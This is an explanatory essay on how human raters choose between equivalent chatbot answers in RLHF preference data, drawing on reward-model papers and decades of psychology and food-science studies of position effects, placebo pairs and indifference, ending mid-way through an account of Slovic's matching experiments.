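# Forced choices between equivalent options: how human raters form preferences and what AI training learns from them

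## Forced choice, indifference and the ratings used to train AI

Companies that build chatbots train them partly on human judgments of which answer is better. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to keep a basil plant alive indoors, and the chatbot produces two answers. Both recommend a sunny windowsill, water when the top of the soil feels dry, and regular picking, but they mention light and water in a different order. A paid rater reads both and would be content with either. The rater has to choose the left or right answer to continue, so the rater clicks left.

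The company's data shows only that the rater chose the answer on the left over the one on the right. It would be the same if the answer on the right had been clearly bad, such as advice to keep the plant in a cupboard.

A forced-choice question requires the rater to pick one option and offers no "equal" or "no preference" answer. A rater with no preference between two options is indifferent, and the two options are a tied pair for that rater. The damage done by forcing a choice on a tied pair depends on how raters make it. If they click left or right at random, their clicks roughly cancel out. If they follow a tie-breaking cue, which is an irrelevant feature such as position or length, their clicks favor options with that feature, and a system trained on them can learn that people want it.

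### From a click to a chatbot's behaviour

The training procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. That version's outline became the standard one.

OpenAI started from GPT-3, a language model trained to continue text. A team of about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which gave between six and 36 pairs per ranking. The researchers used these pairs to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer to a prompt a single score. Its training adjusts it until the answers people preferred tend to score higher. In the last stage, the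 fine-tuned GPT-3 wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

That last stage uses no human labels. The click on the basil answers affects the chatbot only by helping to shape a scoring rule, which then grades answers that no rater has seen.

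The step from clicks to scores usually rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Only the difference between the scores, called the reward margin, affects the predicted choice. A margin of 0 gives A a 50% chance of being chosen, a margin of 1 about 73%, and a margin of 3 about 95%. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded clicks as probable as possible.

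The formula implies that raters will split evenly between two answers of equal worth and will choose a slightly better answer slightly more than half the time. Equality therefore shows up only across many ratings. The formula has no third outcome for a tie. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this weakness by using older extensions of the formula that add one. The formula also places every answer on a single numerical scale, so any two answers are either exactly equal or one outranks the other.

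Many datasets do not contain multiple ratings of the same pair. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) lists one rater per prompt for two earlier datasets, PRISM and Anthropic's HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful" and "harmless"). With only one rating per pair, an arbitrary choice looks the same as a clear preference. A reward model can still average over similar pairs, but this only helps if the choices within them vary at random.

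Close pairs are also fairly common. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues warned that their comparisons often had no clear right answer, especially when the outputs were similar. Such pairs played a large part in their training because both outputs came from the same model. When comparing four texts, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This problem may grow as chatbots improve. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the Anthropic paper behind HH-RLHF, Bai, Jones and colleagues found that their reward model predicted human choices less accurately when both answers scored highly. One reason they gave is that two very good answers tend to have similar scores.

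### Five ways to have no preference

The same click can come out of at least five different situations:

- The options are identical. The chatbot has produced the same text twice.
- The difference is too small to notice. One answer is marginally clearer, and a thousand readers would do slightly better with it, but this reader cannot tell.
- The advantages cancel out. One answer is shorter, the other has a useful tip about drainage, and the rater judges that the two merits come to the same.
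- The rater sees the differences and cannot rank the options. A user has written that a parent has died; one answer consoles, the other explains how to register the death and arrange a funeral. Each is better in its own way, and the rater has no exchange rate between comfort and practical help.
- The rater has no opinion. The answers concern the tuning of a database, and the rater has never used one.

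A choice between equally good options can feel much like a choice between options that resist ranking. Philosophers, among them Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang, distinguish the two with the small-improvement test, in which they slightly improve one of two options, neither of which seemed better, and compare them again. If the options were equal, the improved one must now be better. A rater who held the two basil answers equal should therefore prefer one of them after a spelling mistake in it is corrected. If the same correction to one of the funeral answers leaves the rater as torn as before, as it probably would, then those answers were not equal, although neither was better.

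A rater who believes that one answer is better, but does not know which, will also stay torn after the correction, so the test alone cannot distinguish incomparability from uncertainty. John Broome has argued that "better" is vague in many such cases. The improvement also has to be large enough for the rater to notice. A rater with no opinion about databases will not respond to an improvement that only a database engineer would recognise. In a row of answers, each slightly clearer than the one before, a reader may be unable to tell any two neighbours apart and still see at once that the last is better than the first. The neighbours therefore cannot all be equally good, even though the reader cannot tell them apart.

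Torn raters are a problem for the Bradley-Terry formula. We can call the funeral answer A, the corrected version A+ and the consoling answer B. Raters split evenly between A and B, so the two need the same score. Nearly all raters, say 95%, prefer A+ to A, so A+ must score about 3 points higher than A. The formula then predicts that 95% will also prefer A+ to B. If raters still split evenly between A+ and B, no set of scores fits all three results, and training will settle on compromise scores that are wrong about at least one of the pairs.

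Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser's 1977 essay *Picking and Choosing* draws a related distinction. People choose when they take an option for a reason that favours it over the others. They pick when they are indifferent between the options but have to take one. A shopper facing a row of identical tins, for example, has a reason to take one but no reason to take any particular one. A forced click between identical, indistinguishable or evenly balanced answers is a pick, but the dataset records it as a choice.

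Instructions can give raters a reason to choose between options that would otherwise seem equivalent. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked contractors to compare short clips of simulated robots. For one hopping robot, contractors were told to favour the clip with more movement to the right and, if the clips were roughly tied, the one in which the robot's centre was higher. Contractors who followed this rule chose for a reason the researchers had supplied.

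### What a forced answer might be

RLHF as usually practised treats a click as a report of a preference the rater already held, with noise from fatigue, haste and misreading. Christiano and colleagues included this noise in their model by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random, since people make some mistakes however obvious the better option is.

The best argument for this account is that it predicts people's choices. Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on comparisons held back from training and measured how often people had picked the higher-scoring answer for each gap between the two scores. For helpfulness, the results lay very close to the Bradley-Terry curve; with harmlessness data mixed in, the model was slightly under-confident. Random guessing would not produce that curve. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a reward model could also be perfectly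 calibrated on choices that followed answer length. The researchers had also left out the comparisons in which raters expressed only the weakest preference, which should include most tied pairs.

A rival account holds that people often form the preference while answering. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviewed two decades of experiments and argued that they support this account. Slovic illustrated it with a baseball story from Tversky and Thaler, in which one umpire calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and a third says they "ain't nothing till I call them". The third umpire represents the view that people form preferences when asked for them.

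Most of that evidence consists of preference reversals, in which people rank two options one way when choosing between them and the other way when pricing them. Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran one such study at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, with chips worth 25 cents. One bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each bet is worth 9 chips on average, so a gambler who cared only about the average would have been indifferent between them.

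Players chose the safer bet and the long shot about equally often. When asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Among those who had just chosen the safer bet, 87% still priced the long shot higher. Random error around a stored preference should scatter in both directions, but here the form of the question shifted answers in one direction. People seem to focus on the amount they could win when naming a price, and on the chance of winning when choosing.

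The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding that people reverse their preferences. They added incentives, ran the sessions as economists, and let participants say they were indifferent, but the reversals persisted. An "equal" button may therefore be valuable, but it does not by itself ensure that raters report preferences they already had rather than ones they form while answering. According to Slovic, later researchers did eliminate reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Rating chatbot answers is very different from trading in such a market, and usually nobody penalizes raters for being inconsistent.

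On the most pessimistic account, some answers express no preference. Philip Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), compared the same people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the correlation was so low that many respondents seemed to be answering at random. An answer from someone who holds no view on the matter is called a non-attitude. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply the idea to AI training. They cite survey research in which people answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and in which adding a "don't know" option dramatically changes the distribution of answers. If that option changes the results so much, many of the answers collected without it came from people who would have chosen it. Raters have another reason to answer even when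 they have no preference, because the next task appears only after they click.

Ghafouri and colleagues report inconsistent ratings in existing feedback data, but they expect raters to have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better. They also accept that somebody who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may hold a weak preference worth training on. They object that the usual models treat this person the same as someone who has no preference or whose answers depend on the wording of the question.

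The three accounts may each hold for a different set of pairs, but they make different predictions about tied pairs. If a click is a noisy reading of a stored preference, the rater should be equally likely to choose either option, whatever the layout. If the rater constructs a preference when asked, the choice should change with the wording of the question and with whatever the screen makes prominent. If the click reflects a non-attitude, the choice should not be stable when the same person sees the same pair a month later.

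### What the rating screens allow

Early RLHF projects gave raters a way to report a tie. In the 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues, contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds and pressed a key for left, right, "tie" or "can't tell". The researchers stored a tie as half a vote for each clip and left "can't tell" out of the data. They told contractors to expect "a lot of ties" in one task, balancing a pendulum. When they replaced the humans with a program that knew the true game score, they noted that ties still carried significant information, as long as they were not too common.

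The chatbot projects of 2022 collected signs of raters' indifference but then discarded them. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged contractors to give answers of similar quality the same rank, and dropped the tied pairs before training the reward model. At Anthropic, workers talking with the chatbot saw two replies at each turn, picked one to continue the conversation, and could say how strongly they preferred it. Bai and colleagues kept only comparisons above the weakest preference strength, discarding those where the worker was unsure, and treated the rest as wins of equal weight. Chen and colleagues note that Meta similarly trained its Llama 3 models on pairs in which one response was "better" or "significantly better" and discarded pairs of similar responses.

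Discarding ties keeps arbitrary choices out of the reward model's training data, as long as raters report the ties. It also discards the information that two answers are equally good.

Datasets from 2025 and 2026 follow no common rule. Some let the rater decline to prefer:

- In *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, raters mark response A as good, bad or the "same" relative to B. "Same" means that both are equally good. The instructions for the AI system that labels further pairs use a looser test, a difference in quality that is "not significant", so one project has two definitions of a tie.
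- *Multi-Agent Synergy-Driven Iterative Visual Narrative Synthesis* (2025) had professionals compare slide presentations on five levels, the middle one being similar quality, with a written reason for every judgment.
- For images of public space, *The urban right to AI* (2026) used a slider from −1 to +1 with 0 as neutral. Eighteen participants made 42,235 comparisons, with three criteria on screen for each pair, so a person could be neutral on one criterion and decided on another.

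Other projects give raters no neutral option. Raters for the image dataset in *HPSv3* (2025) must select the picture they prefer. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) describes 20 people judging the same 600 pairs of app screens on a four-point scale, which has no neutral point in order "to require a directional choice". With 20 ratings per pair, an even split is at least visible, but it could come from 20 indifferent people or from two groups with opposite tastes, and it is impossible to tell which from the votes alone.

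*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset of over 40,000 comparisons that includes ties, although its rating scale had no midpoint. Three to five raters judged each pair on six steps, from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better". They could also mark both responses as invalid, but that option recorded poor quality rather than indifference. The researchers kept the three scores that agreed most, removed pairs where those scores differed by more than two points, and averaged and rounded the rest. For some pairs the rounded average was zero, which the dataset labels as equal.

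Only one combination of ratings produces that zero. No rater could enter 0, so two of the three must have found one response slightly better and the third must have found the other slightly better, which means "equal" here is a two-to-one split. Wang and colleagues released these pairs but left them out of reward-model training.

Their results also suggest that how close two answers seem depends on who rates them. Raters of general, scientific and coding answers tended to judge one answer clearly "better", while raters of answers in languages other than English tended to judge the two nearly equal. The two groups of raters came from different vendors. The researchers suspect that the first group's vendor had trained its raters, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger verdicts, though easier prompts might also explain the gap.

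Raters for this dataset had to justify each judgment in a sentence or two. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that only 5.9% of the justifications in the predecessor dataset mentioned style, and attributes this to the instruction to judge substance. This offers little reassurance about tied pairs, since a rater who picked without a preference still has to write a justification.

Another approach is to avoid close pairs. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* introduces Community Alignment, a dataset of about 233,000 comparisons from 3,603 raters in five countries. In each comparison, the rater chose a preferred response out of four. To make the responses differ, the researchers asked one language model to write several at once that "represent diverse values". This should produce fewer near-duplicates, but it may also produce more pairs like the consolation and the funeral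 advice, which are clearly different but which the rater still cannot rank.

*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a dataset of votes that researchers filtered after collecting them. Users of Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous AI models, compared websites that the models had built. The published set of 6,858 votes includes only votes on pairs that differ in at least 5% of their characters, cast by people who spent between one and ten minutes on the sites. The researchers also removed all ties, so anyone who trains on this dataset sees only comparisons that had a winner.

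## What people do when the options are identical

An outsider can rarely tell whether a rater is indifferent between two chatbot answers. But when two options are identical, any preference must come from something other than a difference between them. Psychologists and food scientists have run experiments with identical options for decades, and participants usually state a preference.

### Four pairs of stockings

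The most famous example appears in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson examined how well people can explain their own behaviour. Under the guise of a consumer survey, they asked passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. The 52 participants preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one.

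When the interviewers asked people to explain their choices, nobody mentioned the stockings' position. The interviewers then asked directly whether position might have had an effect. Virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried glance. Nisbett and Wilson took the glance to mean that people doubted either that they had understood the question or that the interviewer was sane.

Nisbett and Wilson found this position effect, a change in choices caused by where or when an option appears, by accident while trying unsuccessfully to sway people with the smell of the garments. They guessed that shoppers may be used to looking around before they commit, which would favour whatever they see last. Nobody predicted the effect, and the evidence came from 52 people, so it is a poor guide to which position people will favour elsewhere. In several other experiments, people favoured different positions.

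The same paper describes a larger study, with 378 people and four nightgowns. Retellings often get this study wrong. For example, the popular PsyBlog summary *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People* describes the nightgowns as identical, but Nisbett and Wilson call them different. People also chose the right-most nightgown more than a quarter of the time, but some may simply have liked one nightgown more than the others. Only the 52 judgments of stockings show people preferring one of several identical things.

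### Were the shoppers wrong about their reasons?

Nisbett and Wilson took the result as evidence that people have little insight into why they choose what they do. Newell and Shanks disagree in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), building on an objection Smith and Miller raised in 1978. People usually inspect a row of items one at a time from left to right, and Wilson and Nisbett later confirmed that the shoppers had done so. Suppose a shopper compares each pair of stockings with the one before and switches to the newer pair whenever it is no worse. If the stockings are identical, the newer pair is never worse, so the shopper switches three times and ends up with the rightmost pair.

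In that case, the shopper who says "quality" is accurately describing how they decided. Position mattered only because it set the order of inspection. Newell and Shanks compare the shopper to someone who views one apartment a day from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to tell this person that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced the choice.

If every shopper had followed the rule perfectly, all 52 would have chosen the right-most pair, but some chose the left-most, so the rule can be only part of the explanation. Even if they followed the rule, the shoppers were wrong to believe that one pair of stockings was better than the rest. Newell and Shanks accept this and defend only the shoppers' account of how they reached that belief.

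*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, argues that sceptics who cite the case as evidence against introspection commit two fallacies. First, they test whether people know what caused the process of deciding, such as the layout of a table, whereas introspection is supposed to give access to the process itself. Second, they treat a shopper's mistaken explanation as a failure of introspection, but explaining a choice afterwards also takes memory and reasoning, and the mistake could lie in either.

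The stockings study would be a problem for anyone who collects ratings even if both replies are right about introspection. A company that asks raters to justify their verdicts, as NVIDIA did for its HelpSteer datasets, gets explanations that raters came up with afterward, but it needs to know what caused the verdicts. A rater could sincerely report that the answer on the left seemed clearer, without knowing that it seemed clearer because it came first.

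### Offering a way out

Asking the shoppers which pair was the best quality implied that one of them was. One remedy is to let people say they have no preference. Food scientists have tried this with placebo pairs, two identical samples that the experimenter presents as if they might differ. Any effect a placebo pair produces comes from the test rather than the samples, as with a dummy pill in a drug trial.

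In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options* (2008), Kim, Lee and colleagues compared three ways of asking people about potato chips, orange juices and chocolate chip cookies. One asked directly which sample people preferred and allowed "no preference" as an answer. The other two asked people to rate each sample separately, on a nine-point scale of liking or on a six-point scale that combined liking with willingness to buy. A majority reported a preference between identical samples.

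The rating scales produced slightly fewer of these false preferences than the direct question. The six-point scale produced the fewest, which Kim and colleagues attribute to its having fewer categories, not to any change in how people judged. Someone rating at random would give both samples the same score one time in six on this scale, compared with one time in nine on the longer one.

Some researchers screen people for later tests by giving them placebo pairs (two identical samples) and keeping only those who answer "no preference". *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics* (Xia, Rivera-Quintero and colleagues, 2014) reports that this often leaves only about 20–35% of the original sample. The other 65–80% state a preference between the identical samples, although they are free not to.

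People also avoid the neutral answer when the samples differ slightly. In *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, Lam, King and colleagues had 90 consumers compare classic with lightly salted chips, and fruit drinks with 8% and 7% sugar, using three procedures. In each procedure, fewer than 30% chose "no preference". The group favoured the saltier chips and the sweeter drink every time, but individuals contradicted themselves between procedures, including some who had been consistent within one. A group can evidently show a small real preference even when many individual answers are unreliable.

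### What counts as a normal number of false preferences

If most people will state a preference between identical samples, a count of stated preferences means little without a baseline. In 2012, Daniel and John Ennis proposed using the proportion of people who state a preference when the two samples are identical, which they called an identicality norm. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014), in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, note that this proportion can depend on the kind of product, so a norm for orange juice may not be valid for cookies.

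Suppose that when people compare two identical juices, 30% say they prefer the first, 30% say they prefer the second and 40% state no preference. A manufacturer then compares a new recipe with the old one. If the answers split the same way, the manufacturer has no evidence that anyone cares about the difference. If they split 45%, 45% and 10%, the recipes are still tied, but far more people state a preference than did for the identical juices. The most likely explanation is that people can taste the difference and disagree about which juice is nicer.

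With a "no preference" option and a norm for app screens, the same reasoning could help to distinguish indifference from opposite tastes among the 20 people who compared such screens. AI training more typically uses three to five raters, who would be too few for this distinction on a single pair, but a project could still make it across thousands of pairs together.

The norm has to be accurate. Christensen and colleagues found that the test Ennis and Ennis had suggested produces too many false positives unless the norm comes from a very large sample. They identified two other tests that work well with the sample sizes food researchers normally use.

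### Why people avoid "no preference"

Food scientists attribute much of the avoidance of "no preference" to demand characteristics, the features of a test that suggest to participants what answer the experimenter wants. People who are handed two cups of juice and asked which is nicer naturally assume the juices differ. Answering "no preference" can then feel like admitting to a poor palate or declining to help. Survey respondents seem to avoid "don't know" for much the same reasons.

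Xia and colleagues tested this with unusual instructions and questions, designed so that the hidden demand no longer pushed people towards a preference. With these, 80–90% of people passed the placebo test, compared with the usual 20–35%. The samples were still identical, and people's sense of taste presumably hadn't changed, so most of the false preferences in ordinary tests probably come from the instructions and questions.

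The wording of the answers matters too. In *Paired Preference Tests*, Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011) found with chips, milk and orange juice that fewer people failed the placebo test when some of the answers were about buying instead of liking. Perhaps people find it easier to admit that either product would do when they are asked about buying, while a question about liking may prompt them to look for a difference.

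Both remedies have risks. Instructions that make "no preference" easy to say may also lead people with a slight but real preference to give that answer. A placebo pair cannot detect this problem, because its samples are identical and no one has a real preference between them. Anyone using the method to check AI raters would also need pairs with a small, known difference.

The taste tests suggest that an "equal" button will identify only some of the ties in AI training data. If raters marked 10% of pairs as equal, they may well have had no preference in many other pairs.

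### Hearing a difference that is not there

Some people who report a difference between identical things seem to perceive one, so social pressure does not explain every false preference. In *Human Decision Making Based on Variations in Internal Noise* (2013), Amitay, Guiraud and colleagues played listeners three tones in a row and asked them to pick the odd one out. The tones were identical, each a tenth of a second long. Listeners had just done a similar task with real differences in pitch, and the researchers had warned them that this one would be very difficult. The response box had only three buttons, one for each tone, so listeners could not answer that the tones were all the same.

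Twenty people each completed 800 trials while electrodes recorded their brain activity, and the researchers analysed the data from 17. These listeners chose the first tone 37.65% of the time, the second 33.75% and the third 28.60%. Random choice would have given each about 33.3%. The overall lean was small, but 15 of the 17 preferred some position, and their preferences varied considerably. The totals must be fairly even partly because opposite preferences cancelled out.

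When the researchers questioned them afterwards, only one of the 20 reported hearing no differences. There is reason to believe the others, because the recordings showed stronger brain activity, on average, for the tones that listeners went on to choose. This difference in activity appeared about 70 to 104 milliseconds after the tone began, when the auditory cortex is registering a sound. Amitay and colleagues attribute it to internal noise, the random fluctuation in any nervous system. In their account, one of three identical tones happens to produce a slightly larger response, and the listener hears that tone as different.

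The gap also appeared in the tenth of a second before the tone. That activity cannot have been a response to the sound, so it may reflect drifting attention or a leaning towards one of the buttons. The evidence also comes from averages over many trials. Because listeners answered in their own time after hearing all three tones, the researchers could not tell when the listeners had decided, or link a single burst of activity to a single choice.

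This kind of tie-breaking is fairly harmless, because a fluctuation that favours the first tone now and the third a moment later will roughly even out over 800 trials, whereas a bias towards one position evens out less readily. Both affected the same listeners, and it is impossible to tell from a single click which one produced it.

Unlike listeners comparing two tones, raters comparing two written answers can go back and reread them. But their attention wanders too, and a rater who happened to be alert for one answer and tired for the other could honestly find the one they read while alert better written.

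### Edges, middles and pairs

Shoppers favoured the last pair of stockings and listeners favoured the first tone, but in many other experiments people favour the middle option. In *Why Didn't I See It Earlier?* (2019), the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel recounts how she needed more than ten years to make sense of these results. Her student Yigal Attali had found that people who do not know the answer to a multiple-choice question tend to guess one of the middle options. Other researchers had reported the same for people taking a can of soup from a shelf, a roll of toilet paper in a stall or a chair in a waiting room. She concluded that people favour the middle in general. Then another student, Eran Dayan, studied menus in the laboratory and in a working restaurant, and found that people were slightly but consistently more likely to choose dishes at the beginning or end of each list.

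Bar-Hillel's 2015 review, *Position Effects in Choice From Simultaneous Displays*, attributes the conflicting results to differences in what each task requires. People don't need to examine identical cans one by one, so they take one that is easy to see and reach, usually one in the middle. Diners read a menu item by item, even though it is all visible at once, and people remember the first and last items in a series best.

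Guessers on multiple-choice tests favour the middle answers, even though these options also have to be read in order. Bar-Hillel explains this as a game of hide-and-seek, in which examiners avoid putting the right answer in a conspicuous place and candidates avoid looking for it there. People who want to find each other choose conspicuous places instead. The economist Thomas Schelling asked Yale students where and when they would go to meet someone in Manhattan if the two had forgotten to agree on a time and place. Almost all said noon, and most said the information booth at Grand Central. According to the summary of the framework in the Association for Psychological Science's *Examining the Mechanics of Different Types of Choice*, people who need to coordinate in this way tend to favour an edge of a list, often the first position.

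Rodway, Schepman and Thoma (2016), in *Reachability Does Not Explain the Middle Preference*, dispute one part of this account. They point out that people also favour the middle of a photograph or a computer screen, where they don't have to reach for anything. They think people follow a rule of thumb that the best items are in the middle. If so, the preference should disappear when all the items are bad, and they found this pattern in data from an earlier experiment. Among three attractive faces or paintings, people chose the middle one 44 times, the left one 26 times and the right one 27 times. Among three unattractive ones, they chose the middle one 28 times, the left one 23 times and the right one 45 times.

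Ease of reach cannot explain why picture quality should matter. But the evidence is thin, since it comes from fewer than 200 choices that Rodway and colleagues pooled after the fact, and neither result was far from what chance might produce. They admit that nobody had run the crucial experiment, in which people name their choice aloud instead of reaching for it. Bar-Hillel published a reply the following month.

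The stocking results do not fit Bar-Hillel's scheme neatly either. Shoppers chose the left-most pair far less often than the right-most, but the scheme predicts an advantage for both ends of the row, because shoppers judging quality had to inspect each pair in turn.

When a screen shows only two chatbot answers, both are at an edge. Bar-Hillel leaves the two-option case to her readers as an exercise. The nearest evidence comes from a wine-tasting study, *Order in Choice Effects of Serial Position on Preferences* (2009), in which Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues told 142 people that they would taste several local wines of one grape variety. Each person actually tasted two to five samples of the same wine and then named a favourite. Of the 32 people who tasted two samples, about 70% preferred the first. Tossing 32 coins would give a split at least that uneven about one time in 20, so this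 result is not strong evidence by itself. But the first sample was also chosen more often than the second and third in all the longer series.

In series of four and five, the last sample also did well, but only among people who knew a lot about wine. Mantonakis and colleagues explain both results with a model in which the first wine becomes the taster's favourite and each new wine has a 30% chance of replacing the current favourite. With four samples, the first wine has to stay the favourite through three comparisons, which happens with probability $0.7^3$, or about 34%. The second has to replace the first and then stay the favourite through two comparisons ($0.3 \times 0.7^2$, or 15%), the third has to replace the favourite and stay through one (21%), and the last only has to replace the favourite (30%). The first and last samples are therefore chosen more often than the middle two, although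 all four are the same wine. People who knew little about wine probably stopped making the comparisons as the series went on, which would remove the advantage of coming last.

In the series of two and three samples, the knowledgeable tasters favoured the first sample more strongly than the other tasters did. A project that hires specialist raters should therefore not assume that they will be unaffected by the order of the options.

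In both the model for wine and the rule that Newell and Shanks suggest for the stockings, people compare each new item with an earlier one. The two differ in which item wins a tie. If the new item wins, the last item comes out on top, and if the current favourite wins, the first item has the advantage. Real tastings can show the opposite of the laboratory result. Quigley-McBride, Franco and colleagues (2018) examined records of 136 whisky tastings, each with seven different whiskies, and found that the last whisky tended to get the highest ratings and was more often the favourite. Theory alone therefore cannot predict whether raters will favour the first answer they read or the second, so each project has to measure it. AI systems that act as judges also have position effects.

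### How one pick affects the next

A rater may judge hundreds of pairs in a session, and the choices are not independent. Amitay and colleagues found that their listeners switched between tones more often than chance, and the tendency was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 listeners individually. The researchers showed a "correct" signal on a random third of the trials, but this feedback affected neither the switching nor the preference for particular positions.

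People who try to produce a random sequence include too few long runs of one outcome, because such runs do not look random to them. Candidates in long multiple-choice tests similarly try to spread their answers evenly over the positions.

People also favour certain positions when they are deliberately trying to be random. In *Position biases in sequential location selection* (Hübner, 2022), 83 people placed ten dots in a square on a screen, imagining raindrops falling on a sheet of paper. The dots clustered at the centre, along the diagonals and along the horizontal and vertical axes. The clustering was stronger when each dot went into an empty square than when earlier dots stayed visible, apparently because people who could see their earlier choices spread the later ones out. Participants also tended to visit the regions in a similar order, at least for the first few dots.

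If AI raters behave like this, someone who has clicked left on four tied pairs in a row may click right on the fifth because a right feels due. That click depends on the previous four rather than on the answers. A simple quality check that counted left and right clicks would miss this, because the totals would be balanced, perhaps more so than if the rater had tossed a coin.

### From identical samples to different answers

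When people prefer one of two identical options, no difference between the options can explain their choice. A stated preference, even a sincere one with reasons, is therefore not enough to show that two things differ. Two answers about a basil plant are a harder case because their different wording could explain a preference.

An experimenter who pours the same wine twice knows there is nothing to choose between the glasses, but a company that shows a rater two real answers doesn't know that they are equivalent, so it can't call a preference false with the same confidence. A rater who picks the answer that starts with sunlight may be clicking left out of habit. But the rater may also find that order slightly easier to follow, and other readers might agree.

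The results for food may also not fully carry over to text, because a reader can compare two short answers side by side, which a taster cannot do with two sips. The reader can see at a glance that the answers match word for word and might take the repetition for a software fault. Pressure to find a difference should be strongest when the answers differ in ways that hardly matter.

Different answers also offer more ways to break a tie. People choosing between identical stockings had only position and the order of inspection to go by, while raters comparing two chatbot answers can also go by length, layout, tone or a confident opening sentence. A company can cancel out any lean to one side by showing each answer on the left to half of the raters and on the right to the other half. Swapping sides does not remove a lean towards longer answers, because the longer answer is longer on either side.

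## What people do when advantages and disadvantages cancel out

Two different chatbot answers can also tie because their merits balance out. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that raters will split evenly between such answers, and most psychological theories of choice in the early 1970s implied the same. Frank Restle, for example, had written that someone choosing between two very different vacations of similar total value would take each about half the time.

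Slovic (1974), in *Consistency of Choice Between Equally-Valued Alternatives*, tested this idea in four experiments, which a journal published the following year. He expected people to be more systematic. In Amos Tversky's elimination-by-aspects model, a car buyer considers one feature at a time, perhaps an automatic transmission and then a price limit, and drops every car that fails until one is left. The buyer doesn't have to weigh one feature against another and can easily defend the result. Slovic predicted that people facing a balanced pair would similarly choose the option that was better on the more important dimension.

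### Making two options equal

To test this, Slovic needed pairs that each person considered equal. He used a method called matching, in which people fill in a missing number so that two options are worth the same to them.

One of his pairs consisted of gift packages. Suppose the first contains $10 in cash and a coupon book worth $32, and the second contains $20 in cash and a coupon book of unstated value. Someone who fills in $18 would give up $14 in coupons for $10 more in cash, so a dollar in coupons is worth about 71 cents to them. If they later have to choose between the packages and keep taking the one with more cash, they are acting as if a coupon dollar were worth less than 71 cents.

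### Slovic's four experiments

In the first experiment, 41 male students at the University of Michigan matched two pairs of options. One pair was two baseball players who differed in batting average and home runs, and the other was two teams that differed in the share of games they had won against the best and the worst team in the league. Three weeks later, and again a week after that, the students ranked four players and four teams, including the pairs they had matched. Slovic surrounded these questions with unrelated tasks to make the students less likely to remember their earlier answers.

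Of the matched players, 22 students ranked the one with the better batting average higher both times, six ranked the home-run hitter higher both times and 13 switched. If they had ranked the players at random, about 10 would have favoured batting average both times, about 10 would have favoured home runs both times and the rest would have switched. For the teams, 26 students twice favoured the one with the better record against the best team, five twice favoured the other and 10 switched.

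Slovic had decided himself which dimensions were more important, although 12 of 14 students in a pilot survey agreed with him about batting averages. In the second experiment, he let participants decide. At the University of Oregon, 101 students matched ten pairs, including car tires, routes to work and applicants to college. They chose between the matched options later in the same session and again a week later, after dividing 100 points between the two dimensions to show how much each mattered.

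In 78% of first-round choices, students picked the option that was better on the dimension they considered more important. The figure was lowest, at 64%, for athletes who differed in chin-ups and sit-ups, and highest, at 88%, for the gift packages. It tended to be higher when one dimension was clearly more important than the other. On average, students gave the more important dimension 58 points for the athletes and 73 for the gifts.

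The second round produced almost the same percentages, and 80% of answers matched those from the week before. If each answer simply had a 78% chance of following the main dimension, only about 66% would have matched. Some students may have remembered their choices, but giving the same answer twice evidently does not prove that a rater preferred one option to begin with.

Critics had complained that matching questions are hard to answer and give people little reason to think carefully. So for the third experiment, Slovic had 14 student smokers find their points of indifference by making choices. Each student compared combinations of cigarettes and money with a fixed bundle, such as $4.00 and no cigarettes, to find the boundary between combinations they would accept and those they would refuse. All the points on that boundary should have been worth the same to the student. Two or three days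 later, the students chose between pairs of points from their own boundaries, knowing they would receive their choice from one randomly selected pair.

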